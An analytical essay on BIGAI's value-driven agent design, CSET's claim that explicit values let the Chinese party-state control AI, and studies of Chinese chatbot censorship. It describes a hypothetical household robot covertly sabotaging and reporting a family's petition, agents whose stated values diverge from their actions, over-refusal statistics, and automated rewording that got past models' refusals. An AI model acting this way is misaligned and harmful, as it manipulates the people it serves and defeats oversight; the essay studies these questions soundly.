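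The argument also confuses having needs with understanding other people's. A waiter can tell that a customer is hungry without being hungry himself. If the purpose is to find unmet human needs, the designers could have the agent model those needs without giving it a desire for its own comfort. Zhu's group would probably reply that an agent has no reason to act on a need it doesn't feel, and that concern for others grows out of concern for oneself. Children may develop roughly that way, but He and colleagues offer no evidence that a machine has to.

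### Trust in skills and trust in values

He and colleagues ask whether one general intelligence could create another. They answer that this depends on trust, which they divide into trust in an agent's skills and trust in its values. People look for both in each other. Parents hiring a babysitter want to know that she can cook and handle an emergency, but also that she cares what happens to the children, which they can't judge from her cooking.

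The researchers want an agent to understand its own skills and values first, so that it can use theory of mind to recognise the values of others and then build mutual trust with people, digital agents and robots. They concede that their present design may not fully understand its own structure without further learning, and compare this to people's limited knowledge of their own minds.

One objection is that an agent can display values it doesn't have, as confidence tricksters do. Zhu's design partly answers this, because the agent would report the same selected values that its planner uses. A person's account of their own motives has no such guaranteed connection to what they do. But if training has taught the planner to favour something else, the agent could report its selected values truthfully while acting differently.

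He and colleagues say that trust is key to agents' "self-discovery, self-replication, and continuous evolution" and should eventually allow agents to shape themselves. This ambition may worry some readers, because an agent that can reshape itself can presumably reshape its values, and having trusted the old version would then be no particular reason to trust the new one.

### Conflicting values in the training data

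In Question 4 of the CUV paper's closing discussion, He and colleagues argue that AI needs a value system. They use ChatGPT as a contrast, saying it learned from a huge range of human conversation, which contains many value systems that often conflict. As a result, they argue, its answers can contradict each other or "deviate from mainstream societal norms". They propose "predefining clear values and principles" so that AI systems will be useful and "aligned with societal needs".

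The chatbots that reversed their political answers in Yu's test are a small example of this problem. A company that wants consistent behaviour from a language model has to work against some of what the model learned.

But companies do work against it, which the article leaves out. The article describes ChatGPT as a system trained to mimic conversation. That is a fair description of the early stage of training, but OpenAI then fine-tuned the model to favour some of the values in the data over others. A fairer comparison would be between predefined values and fine-tuned ones.

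Predefining the values would not remove the conflicts either. Privacy can conflict with responsibility however clearly a designer writes both down, although people could at least see which one the agent had selected. Predefining values is also somewhat at odds with the rest of the paper, in which V grows as the agent imitates more experienced people. An agent that learned from many different people would pick up conflicting values, just as a language model does from its data.

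The phrase "societal needs" is vague about who decides what society needs. In a Chinese journal article it could refer to the Party's list, but a company in any country might also use it in a brochure. The context suggests needs closer to those of customers than to those of a government, since "practically valuable" comes just before the phrase in the same sentence and the text then turns immediately to entrepreneurs and products. However, "mainstream societal norms" is harder to read as commercial.

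### Explaining and restricting an agent's motives

Zhu and his colleagues write that scientists should find out why and how a general intelligence reaches its conclusions, as well as how it can perform tasks, and that safety and ethical alignment should be central requirements. Named values help explain why a system reached a conclusion. If a robot left a pan on the stove to answer the door, for example, an engineer could look up whether it had put courtesy ahead of safety.

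Zhu has also presented this as a way to keep control. At the AI safety conference SafeAI 2023, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, asked how people could keep general agents in check. According to the *Science* feature, Zhu replied that designers could "gradually loosen the capability and value space of agents", giving them more freedom once they had proved safe. He compared this to robots, which began in cages and gained permissions step by step, and to self-driving cars, which operate on specific roads. He added that people would control agents better if they could represent the agents' cognitive architecture explicitly and understand how it worked.

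The strongest practical argument for the design is probably that it lets a developer choose an agent's motives. A developer can restrict a language model's tools and permissions, but the model has no list of motives from which to remove any. With a CUV agent, a developer could in principle leave out the desire for wealth, for example, and add it only after years of good conduct, if at all.

The order in which the framework adds values makes the plan harder to carry out, though. If designers loosened the value space from V0 upwards, the most tightly restricted agent would also be the most selfish. It might be harmless because, like a toddler, it could do very little. To make it safe for other reasons, designers would have to give it some V+ values from the start. The paper does not discuss whether an agent could care about responsibility before it had satisfied its own needs. A small V would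 also slow the agent's learning, so Zhu's cage would make it less capable.

Zhu's interest in control doesn't mean he expects catastrophe. In the 2023 exchange he spoke of preventing potential threats to humanity from future agents. In July 2026 he told the Shanghai conference that talk of human extinction was to a considerable extent marketing by AI companies, which benefit when their products sound dangerous. He accused the American company Anthropic of using the supposed danger of its model Mythos 5 as a selling point. He also said that AI safety and regulation were still important.

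### The state in Zhu's recent statements

China Science Daily (中国科学报) published Zhu's June 2026 keynote at an innovation conference as *科技与人文深度融合，AI让生活更精彩* (2026). The keynote presents the state mainly as a supporter and a customer. Zhu notes that the Beijing government mentioned TongTong in its 2025 work report, and describes a simulator that BIGAI built from a real urban district, with data on a population in the millions. He says it has helped with traffic congestion and emergency evacuation, and offers it as a "social laboratory" for governing very large cities. He also credits China's organisation, ability to mobilise and strategic planning with getting the country through earlier upheavals such as the layoffs at state-owned companies.

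Most of what he says about values in the keynote concerns people. He thinks that as machines take over routine work, people's main strength will be what he calls 德力, roughly "moral power", which combines value judgement, social understanding and the search for meaning. This doesn't fit easily with his research programme, because if BIGAI succeeds in building agents with sound values and social understanding, people will have less of an advantage in the area where he tells them to look for one.

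The speech in Shanghai three weeks later was more political. Zhu linked AI leadership to national security and to a country's power to speak for its own system, and called for a "Chinese narrative" of general intelligence. He recalled saying in January 2025 that the dominant narrative was shifting from globalisation to Donald Trump's "Make America Great Again". He argued that Washington, Wall Street and Silicon Valley had together promoted large models to draw the world's capital and talent to the United States. One of the listed topics was using a general-intelligence platform to support government, commercial and civilian users.

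His nationalism concerns who sets the research agenda, and he describes the values a machine should have in different terms. He told Tencent Technology that a general system should act in line with human values and social norms. In the *Science* feature he called Chinese teachings of the heart "crucial" to guiding machines towards conduct that benefits people. Some readers may suspect that the Party decides what counts as "social norms", but his claim still differs from the regulators' demand for core socialist values.

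### The claim that language models are not enough

Much of Zhu's case depends on his belief that language models will not lead to general intelligence. If they will, a laboratory has less reason to build a new architecture, and safety would be the only reason left to build in explicit values. He told the Shanghai audience that a language model is a statistical tool for matching patterns, with no real understanding, reasoning or grasp of cause and effect. He told Tencent Technology that making the models bigger is like handing a student piles of exam papers without teaching them how to think. He granted that the models are useful for chat, writing and help with code, but he considers usefulness separate from general intelligence.

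Tencent, which builds language models, presented the opposing case alongside the interview. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are still investing heavily because they see plenty of room to improve architectures and reasoning and to combine text with images and other inputs. Leading Chinese companies generally take the more modest position that large models may not be the end point but are the most efficient tool available now. Caixin's *China’s Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), a commentary that presents BIGAI's work as China's own path, claimed in May that leading academics and companies were "quietly abandoning" the belief in scale. The investment Tencent described makes that hard to believe of the largest firms.

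Recent results have badly weakened the claim about reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test is a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which players have to work out the aim for themselves. People can solve all of the games. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that the best of the leading models scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March. By September, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. An unfamiliar game without instructions is close to the sort of situation that Zhu thought pattern matching could not handle, though the foundation does not claim that the model is a general intelligence.

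Mathematics followed a similar course. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. It is no longer reasonable to call such systems fluent talkers that can't reason, whatever is going on inside them.

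These systems differ greatly from the models of 2022 because their developers have added training by trial and error, tools and ways of managing memory. Zhu could reply that their success supports his view that more data and computing power would not be enough. This is plausible, but it gives up most of the argument for starting again, since the companies made these additions to language models without needing a separate set of values.

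The record of AI agents in research is more favourable to him. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and newer models may do better. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities".

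That remark bears on self-set goals, the part of Zhu's position that has held up best. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the goal, but the game's designer set it. Likewise, an agent that breaks a research question into smaller steps is choosing how to pursue someone else's goal. This may reflect a choice by companies more than a limit of the technology, as few of them would want a product that decided to work on something else. Because Zhu's definition includes self-generated tasks, he would not count a system as generally intelligent even if it did every job in the world superbly on request, and no test result could settle that part of the dispute.

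Chinese researchers also disagree about whether models can learn continuously, as an agent with growing skills and values would have to. In January 2026 Yao Shunyu, a principal researcher at Tencent, said that people did not know how to achieve long-term memory or continual learning, or whether it was possible, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Six months later Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, wrote to his staff that researchers were already solving both problems, along with getting models to evaluate themselves. According to OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나*, his evidence is that models can now take in very long texts and look up stored information, which approaches memory, and that companies release new versions every few months or weeks, which he considers close to continual learning. The second point is weak, because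 the company updates the model between versions and the model doesn't learn from being used.

Tang's letter also undercuts Zhu. Tang plans to write human ethics, social norms and national law into the "value function" of Zhipu's own models, so he thinks a company on the language-model path can build values in at a deep level. He has not shown that this works.

In arguing for embodiment, the view that an intelligent agent needs a body and surroundings to act in, Zhu has compared language models to a brain in a vat, which can talk but has no real connection between its words and the world. The comparison fits text-only chatbots better than models that process images and operate computers. TongTong's surroundings are also simulated, so her contact with the physical world is indirect too. Zhu can still argue that she learns by acting among objects and people, while a language model learns most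 of what it knows from descriptions. High scores on games and mathematics do not show whether that difference matters for everyday physical tasks, such as working in a kitchen.

He now puts more weight on social intelligence, which includes guessing intentions, understanding hints and knowing who is responsible for what. At the 2026 conference he called it the last barrier to general intelligence and said that every large model hands in a blank exam paper on it. That is surely an exaggeration, since an ordinary chatbot can explain a hint or guess why a colleague is annoyed. It is less clear whether a model can do this reliably with real people, over months and with something at stake, and that question applies equally to TongTong.

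## The argument that explicit values give the party-state a direct route

Zhu hopes that people will trust machines whose values they share. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a CSET report from January 2025, ends by arguing that the same idea gives the Chinese Communist Party a way to keep general AI loyal to the Party. Most of the report documents Chinese scientists' doubts about language models. Its lead author, William Hannas, was previously the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, and his co-author Maximilian Riesenhuber is a neuroscientist at Georgetown.

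They don't number their steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Language models resist top-down censorship because nobody can see how they work inside.
2. Fine-tuning a model on approved answers does not guarantee approved answers to new questions.
3. Designers can choose the values of an agent that acts on stated values.
4. The Chinese state wants AI that supports its ideology.
5. General AI built this way would therefore stay within the Party's bounds and reinforce its ideology, "potentially forever".

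Hannas and colleagues describe this as one of three things that Zhu's approach would achieve. The other two are giving an agent a reason to explore and learn, and replacing the ad hoc guardrails around language models with principles inside the agent. Zhu makes both these claims himself. Hannas and colleagues add that he "addresses the fear" among China's rulers that large models will subvert the autocracy, but they quote nothing from him about such a fear.

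### The evidence for each step

None of the report's 96 notes supports the sentence about "socialist Party values". That proves little by itself, because the sentence is in a short summary without notes, but the discussion leading up to it doesn't cite a source that connects Zhu's design with the Party's values either. The closest is a note to the Interim Measures of 2023, which Hannas and colleagues cite when discussing the government's early concern with the safety of language models. Article 4 of the Measures does demand core socialist values, but from chatbot services.

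To support the point that language models are opaque, they quote Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and critic of the technology, who called the models "black boxes" that people can never fully rein in. Marcus made the remark in an article about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and was talking about whether people could trust AI. The CSET authors themselves inferred that opaque models are also hard to censor. Six months earlier, an article in the Taipei Times (2024) had also said that a black box is inherently difficult to censor, and reported that some Chinese companies were building a separate layer to do the censoring.

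*Digital freedom* (2026), a commentary reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project, gives a reason censorship of chatbots might fail. China's Great Firewall works at chokepoints, by blocking websites and filtering search results, whereas a chatbot can lead its user astray in a private conversation. I think this underestimates the censors, because the company that runs a chatbot handles every message and can filter them all. A censor can also block a model's output without understanding how the model works.

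On fine-tuning, Hannas and colleagues rely mainly on their own reasoning. To support their claim that the method has "no guarantee of success", they refer to their earlier comparison of correcting a language model to a game of whack-a-mole. They also cite a 2024 study by Utkarsh Agarwal and colleagues, who put the same ethical dilemmas to several models in different languages. The models disagreed with one another, and even a single model's answers varied widely by language. This is good evidence that models are inconsistent, but it doesn't show how consistent a model becomes when a company trains it hard on one set of political answers. Waight (2026) notes that DeepSeek's R1 model produced output close to the Chinese government's political preferences, and Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found that some Chinese models kept their Chinese political correctness even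 after Japanese companies had retrained them.

The "no guarantee" objection also sets a demanding standard, which Hannas and colleagues apply only to language models. A CUV agent could misjudge a new situation too, because it would have to learn from experience what serves each of its values.

They cite a September 2023 article by Zhu and the Tong Test paper for the claim that designers can choose an agent's values. These sources show that Zhu wants value-driven agents and that BIGAI's test grades their values, but not that anyone has chosen the Party's values for those agents.

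The state's wish for ideologically supportive AI is the best-supported part of the argument, and more evidence has appeared since. In late 2025 Zhao Weidong, a deputy head of Beijing's propaganda department, wrote in Study Times, a publication close to the Party, that the authorities should "strengthen value guidance over algorithms" and ensure that technology helps spread core socialist values. The Common Sense's *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems* quotes the article. Despite that headline, Zhao was writing about how people apply technology and what it spreads, and his words apply at least as well to a news feed as to an agent with its own goals.

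### Zhu's words about trust

Hannas and colleagues ask how alternatives to language models would improve things "from the state's perspective", and write that Zhu has an answer. But the words they quote come from a 2023 article in which Zhu was answering a different question, whether the rapid development of AI was bound to pose a threat. He wrote that people fear AI because they distrust big models, and he separated trust in ability from trust in values, as the CUV paper later did. In CSET's translation, he concluded that "the core of trust between people is value identity".

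"Value identity" is probably a translation of 价值认同, which means identifying with or approving of somebody's values. Zhu was describing how people come to trust one another, and the quoted passage does not mention the Party or the state.

They also quote him as saying that large models must understand human values before anyone can safely use them in areas important to "the national economy and people's livelihood", a stock Chinese phrase for the things a country depends on, such as food and energy. Zhu seems to mean that a machine shouldn't run a power grid if it doesn't understand what people care about. Hannas and colleagues infer that values must ensure that what the system learns "meets the needs of the nation and the people", which goes considerably further than understanding what people value.

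Their summary also gives two accounts of whose values the machine would hold. When they discuss safety, they describe a value system "matching that of its users", but in the next paragraph the values are the Party's. The two could be the same if the user were a government ministry, though they might differ in an ordinary household. By Zhu's reasoning, someone who disagreed with the Party would have less reason to trust a machine that held the Party's values.

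A more charitable argument leads from Zhu's words to the CSET conclusion. Chinese officials decide which systems may operate in sensitive areas, so in practice their trust matters most. An official choosing an agent to manage a railway would want to know whose interests it would serve, and would find shared values reassuring. Zhu runs a state-backed institute and sits on a national advisory body, so he may well have thought of this.

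He can certainly argue in the state's terms, but he did not need a machine with Party values to do so when he called for China to take its own path in January 2025. The title of that piece, which CSET translates in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, describes the race as a struggle to control the narrative.

### Filtering answers and setting goals

The argument is better than its notes suggest, because controlling what an agent wants would reach much further than controlling what a chatbot says.

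China's present controls mostly restrict answers. *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, observes that companies censor at the point where they serve the public, because it is the easiest place to comply with the Interim Measures. According to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, developers must in practice also keep politically sensitive data out of training. Neither kind of control gives a system goals to pursue, because a filter acts only when a forbidden subject comes up and missing data only leaves a model ignorant.

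Suppose a household robot that has harmony among its values hears the family planning a petition against a local factory. In the CUV framework, its value selector might activate harmony without any request from the family, and its planner might imagine a future scene in which they have dropped the idea. The robot would then set itself the task of making that happen. It could suggest an outing on the day of a petition meeting, misplace the leaflets, or mention the plan to a neighbourhood official. A speech filter would probably catch none of this, since every sentence the robot spoke could be innocent.

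A goal would also be harder to evade than a filter. People get around filters with coded language, but an agent that cared about harmony would respond to the petition whatever the family called it. This advantage may be shrinking, because Lawfare reports that AI can help Chinese platforms detect coded language more effectively and spot viral posts before they spread.

The 2026 CUV paper, which appeared after the CSET report, suggests a further reason to take the charge seriously. He and colleagues argue that an agent learns only the skills its values call for. If so, an agent whose values did not call for political curiosity would have little reason to learn about politics. It might never seek out the range of opinions that a language model absorbs in training, so its developers would have less to suppress.

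Officials would also find a stated value easier to check. At present they test models by asking questions. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had required ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI to take part in reviews of whether their models "embody core socialist values" (reproduced in part in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*). Reviewers cannot anticipate every question users will ask. With an explicit design, an official could demand the list of values, require an entry for patriotism, and check that it was still there after the next update. If it was missing, the official would know what had changed and could ask the company who had changed it.

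The entry would show only that the agent had a value labeled "patriotism." It is harder to know whether officials could make that value mean what they wanted. But bureaucracies often settle for checking that the required words appear where they should, so even a superficial check might appeal to them.

### Would the state want such an agent?

A government that wants AI to support its ideology might still not want AI that acts on that ideology unprompted. When a censored chatbot fails, it produces an embarrassing sentence that the company can delete, but a value-driven agent could do something embarrassing, possibly for reasons its owners had approved. A robot that valued harmony might hide a petition from officials to avoid a quarrel, or promise a family a settlement that the local government did not intend to pay.

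Hannas and colleagues write that the government's early concern with the "safety" of language models should be understood in the context of censorship. The Chinese word, 安全, means both safety and security. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *The party’s AI*, a policy brief on AI and human rights, in a section headed "AI safety as political control in China". This reading fits the 2023 rules well, but Chinese leaders' worries may have widened since then. One expert in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes Xi's speech at the conference as his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. The same commentary says it is still unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match what people intend, in the way that international safety researchers do. If they do worry about losing control, it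 would be odd for them to ask for an agent that sets its own tasks.

China's plans also don't suggest that the leadership considers language models too dangerous to build on. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes a passage from the five-year plan that supports exploring paths to general AI and also promotes general-purpose and industry-specific large models. Hannas and colleagues could reply that the state is hedging between large models and other approaches, and they do say that China invests in both. But if so, the Party's fear of large models isn't strong enough to stop it from spreading them through the economy.

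They don't explain what they mean by "potentially forever". If they mean the machine's values would never change, the CUV design doesn't fit, because its agents can change their priorities after negative feedback and pick up new values by imitation. The Party probably wouldn't want unchanging values anyway. It adopted its list of twelve only in 2012, and a machine with frozen values might defend a line the leadership had dropped. If they mean the Party could keep rewriting the values as its line changed, the claim is more plausible. But anyone else who gained control of the system, including a reforming government, could rewrite them just as easily.

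### Later versions of the claim and doubts about it

Neither Zhu nor BIGAI seems to have answered the charge in public. Most later writers on Chinese values in AI make related claims that don't depend on BIGAI's design.

Johnson argued in October 2025 that success in pursuing general AI would bind the technology to party-state governance and shape how systems are "aligned, deployed, and exported". The controls he describes are institutional. The state builds computing centres, funds research and competitions, and sets standards for evaluation, safety and ethics, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance apply the results on a large scale. He mentions the founding of BIGAI but doesn't discuss its theory of values. On his account the Party could control general AI whatever its architecture, so a separate set of values would at most give it one more means of control.

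Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, comes closer to the concern raised in the CSET paper. His *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) describes a contest over "encoded values", the ethics that designers build into a technology deliberately or without noticing. He thinks China has been far more deliberate about this than the United States, citing the rules on core socialist values as evidence. But he also writes that developers can instil a particular moral vision in today's AI systems, or remove one, which makes a separate value module unnecessary.

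Drexel's history of the internet also gives reason to doubt that designing values into a technology makes them last. American engineers built the network on libertarian principles, with open protocols and no central control, but China turned it into a tool of surveillance and censorship. A machine built around the Party's values could presumably change just as much if someone else controlled it.

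The CSET authors have presented the charge inconsistently. In May 2025 Hannas and colleagues repeated it in their report on Wuhan, citing their January report. In December, three of them and a new co-author published *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), on AI that learns by acting in physical or simulated surroundings. Its summary does not mention Party values and describes China as on a path to general AI "more aligned with the totality of human expression". The change may just reflect the different subject, but a reader who started with the December report would get a much friendlier picture of similar research.

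Among the more sceptical accounts, Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, a newsletter article from March 2026, comes closest to answering the CSET report, though without naming it. Its author, who has taken part in discussions between Chinese, American and European experts, thinks that outsiders construct "exaggerated narratives", such as speculation about a secret programme like the Manhattan Project, because Chinese officials say so little about general AI. The warning is fair but applies only weakly to Hannas and colleagues, who drew on dozens of public Chinese sources and went beyond them mainly in their conclusion about the Party.

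The same article reproduces remarks Zhu made to CGTN about TongTong. He describes her growing up among toys, then in an apartment with parents, grandparents and a younger brother, and later in a kindergarten. He says nothing about ideology. This is only weak evidence of his intentions, because CGTN broadcasts to foreigners and he would be unlikely to announce a plan for machines loyal to the Party there.

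## The view that language models already give the state a shorter route

CSET's charge against BIGAI depends partly on its claim that language models are hard to control. If Chinese companies can already keep an ordinary chatbot within the Party's limits, the state has much less need for an agent with a value module.

Nobody seems to have made this comparison in print. Yu came closest in 2024, concluding that alignment training (fine-tuning a model towards approved answers) and keyword filters could together make chatbots reflect the values Beijing endorses. She was not writing about value modules, though, so the idea of a shorter route is an inference. It holds only if the rules on language models are specific enough to shape them and the models conform.

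### How the rules act on a language model

The Interim Measures of 2023 require providers to uphold core socialist values but don't specify how an engineer would do it. The detail is in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on a technical document that TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024. The standard's listed drafters include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and Peking University, but not BIGAI.

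An appendix lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of content that violates socialist core values. These eight include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, pornography, and "false and harmful information". The appendix doesn't mention friendliness, dedication or patriotism. Under this standard, a company upholds socialist values by keeping out forbidden content, which is far easier than teaching a machine to be patriotic.

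Control starts with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a company must sample it, and may not use it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collection, the company must sample the data again, with the same limit, and then filter everything it plans to use. Assessors should check at least 4,000 items by hand and at least 10% of the data with software. At least 96% of the items checked by hand and 98% of those checked by software should be clean. Companies that use foreign data, which here includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data.

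The next stage is alignment training, where the company must treat the safety of the model's output as one of its main measures of quality. The standard suggests collecting questions that draw bad answers from the model, training it on them and testing it again. It also suggests fine-tuning on examples that people have labelled for safety. The labellers must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws. A second person must approve every safety label, while ordinary labels need only spot checks.

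Keyword lists catch some of what training misses. A company should have at least 10,000 keywords, including 200 or more for each of the eight socialist-values risks, and update the list every week. It uses the list to clean data and screen what users type, and it must set a threshold for suspending users who keep entering forbidden material. A model that runs on the user's device needs a built-in module that checks its output against a keyword list and updates when the device goes online. This existing rule would presumably also require such a filter in a household robot with a language model on board.

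The company also needs at least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or more for each of the eight risks, and should refresh them monthly. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these for a manual check and 1,000 for an automated one. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output before any further processing, so a company can't pass by filtering the answers of a model that would otherwise fail. Hannas and colleagues objected that fine-tuning offers no guarantee, but the regulators don't require one, since a model can pass with up to 10% of its answers unacceptable.

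Another test limits how often a model can refuse to answer. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set, which it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those in another, which it ought to answer. The second set has to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever politics came up would fail, so developers have to teach it an acceptable way to discuss these subjects.

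The last step is filing with the Cyberspace Administration. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that any service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before release. They report that 238 services completed the process in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

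Officials also check after release. In a campaign from April to July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had improved its software for blocking politically sensitive content. The standard is less strict than it looks, because only the 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass rate are in the main text, while the other figures come from an appendix of reference methods. CSET, which translated the document, doubts how far officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete hard and replace their models quickly.

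### Chinese and foreign models on political questions

Pan and Xu also asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and pages of the Chinese Wikipedia that the government had blocked individually. Each model answered each question in 100 separate conversations, in random order.

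When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. DeepSeek got about 22% of its answers completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

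The gap shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics. It should have stayed about as large if it came from Chinese training data or weaker technology instead of censorship. The models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The version of ChatGLM in the study, the most open of the Chinese models, came out before the Interim Measures took effect. These findings suggest that regulation explains the gap, though Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove it, and that ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its openness. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the exact percentages are out of date.

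In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested mostly newer models, including Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8 Max and GPT-5.5, on 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The requests varied in whether they involved organising people or just stating an opinion, whether they supported or opposed the government, and where the activity took place. Within each set, only the city names and the word for the government changed, so each model's refusals can be compared across places. A model that is timid in general would refuse everywhere. The table shows how often the models refused requests in English.

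| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When asked for the same plan for Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to organise people, but only 33% of requests to express an opinion. Political scientists found something similar on Chinese social media more than a decade ago, when censors left up much criticism but removed posts that might lead people to act together. The models seem to have acquired much the same pattern without anyone writing it into a value module.

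However, they apply it more crudely than the censors did. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests that only criticised the government. They could evidently tell criticism from organising, because three of them correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time when asked to classify the requests. They also refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. An agent that really wanted what the Party wants might have helped with some of these, although the Party may distrust even supportive crowds that it didn't organise itself.

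Liu and colleagues point out that rulers learn about corruption and failed policies partly from the complaints they tolerate, so a chatbot that refuses to help people complain deprives the government of some of that information. The companies have little reason to care, since an unnecessary refusal harms them less than a forbidden answer.

The experiment doesn't show where the refusals come from. The researchers counted blocks by a company's platform as refusals, so a filter that reacted to "Beijing" near "petition" could have produced part of the pattern. The experiment also doesn't show that Chinese models are more cautious about politics in general. On a separate set of harmful requests, such as help with a coup or rigging an election, the Chinese models' extra caution about politics was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

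Refusal is also only one form of political conformity. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models deflected in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. They sent users to official channels or hedged until the answer was useless. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek on 646 sensitive topics, found few refusals but many answers that replaced critical material with official framing. On political subjects, the model's visible reasoning also tended to differ from its final answer. A propaganda official would probably prefer these reframed answers to refusals, because a refusal shows the user that something is missing.

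Conformity varies a lot between models. In *R1dacted* (2025), QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and found a split between Chinese models aimed at users abroad and those aimed at users at home. This split is what one would expect if companies adjust their models to whichever regulator they answer to. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, found some censorship in all 14 models they tested, including Western and Russian ones, mostly directed at the provider's home audience.

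The Chinese state has some influence over language models even without regulating AI. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, links government control of the media to the output of commercial models, and finds that they describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports this pattern for GPT-4o and Claude Opus, which no Chinese regulator has approved. The government fills the Chinese-language internet with its own material and deletes much of the rest, so its material ends up in the training data of foreign as well as Chinese models.

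### Rewording, translation and retraining

The argument would be weaker if users could easily undo the models' conformity. Liu and colleagues used an automated search that reworded each request up to 64 times. Among English requests that the Chinese models had at first refused, the search obtained the requested help in 74.5% of cases. Claude and Gemini were much more resistant, so the weakness doesn't seem inherent to language models. The result is preliminary, and the 144 requests in this test were mostly about helping authoritarians, which is different from a citizen asking about Tiananmen. Most citizens also wouldn't try 64 times. China's internet controls have long worked by making information tiresome to get, and a chatbot that answers only persistent users fits that approach.

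Translation makes less difference. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a request to organise people raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points in English and 29 in Chinese. Mentioning China raised the rate much less in Chinese than in English, partly because the models deflected where they would have refused in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persists across languages. It also passes to smaller models that other developers train on R1's output. A keyword filter on DeepSeek's website could not cause this, so at least part of the censorship must be in the model's parameters. Yu had already noticed in 2024 that DeepSeek gave pro-government answers both on its own site and on Hugging Face, an open platform where Chinese filters don't apply.

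Retraining can remove much of R1's censorship. DeepSeek publishes the model's parameters, so anybody with enough computing power can train it further. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups have fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to questions it used to avoid, and their versions refuse less while reasoning as well as before. The article concludes that the censorship is neither a "thin detachable mask" nor part of the model's essence. Ito and Takaguchi, by contrast, found that Chinese political tendencies survived in models that Japanese companies had retrained. Those companies were probably more interested in improving the models' Japanese than in changing their politics, which would explain the result.

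None of this matters very much for control inside China. The company that serves the model to the Chinese public has to file it, and it won't file a version whose restrictions a foreign laboratory has removed. The state does lose control over copies abroad, but it had little there to begin with.

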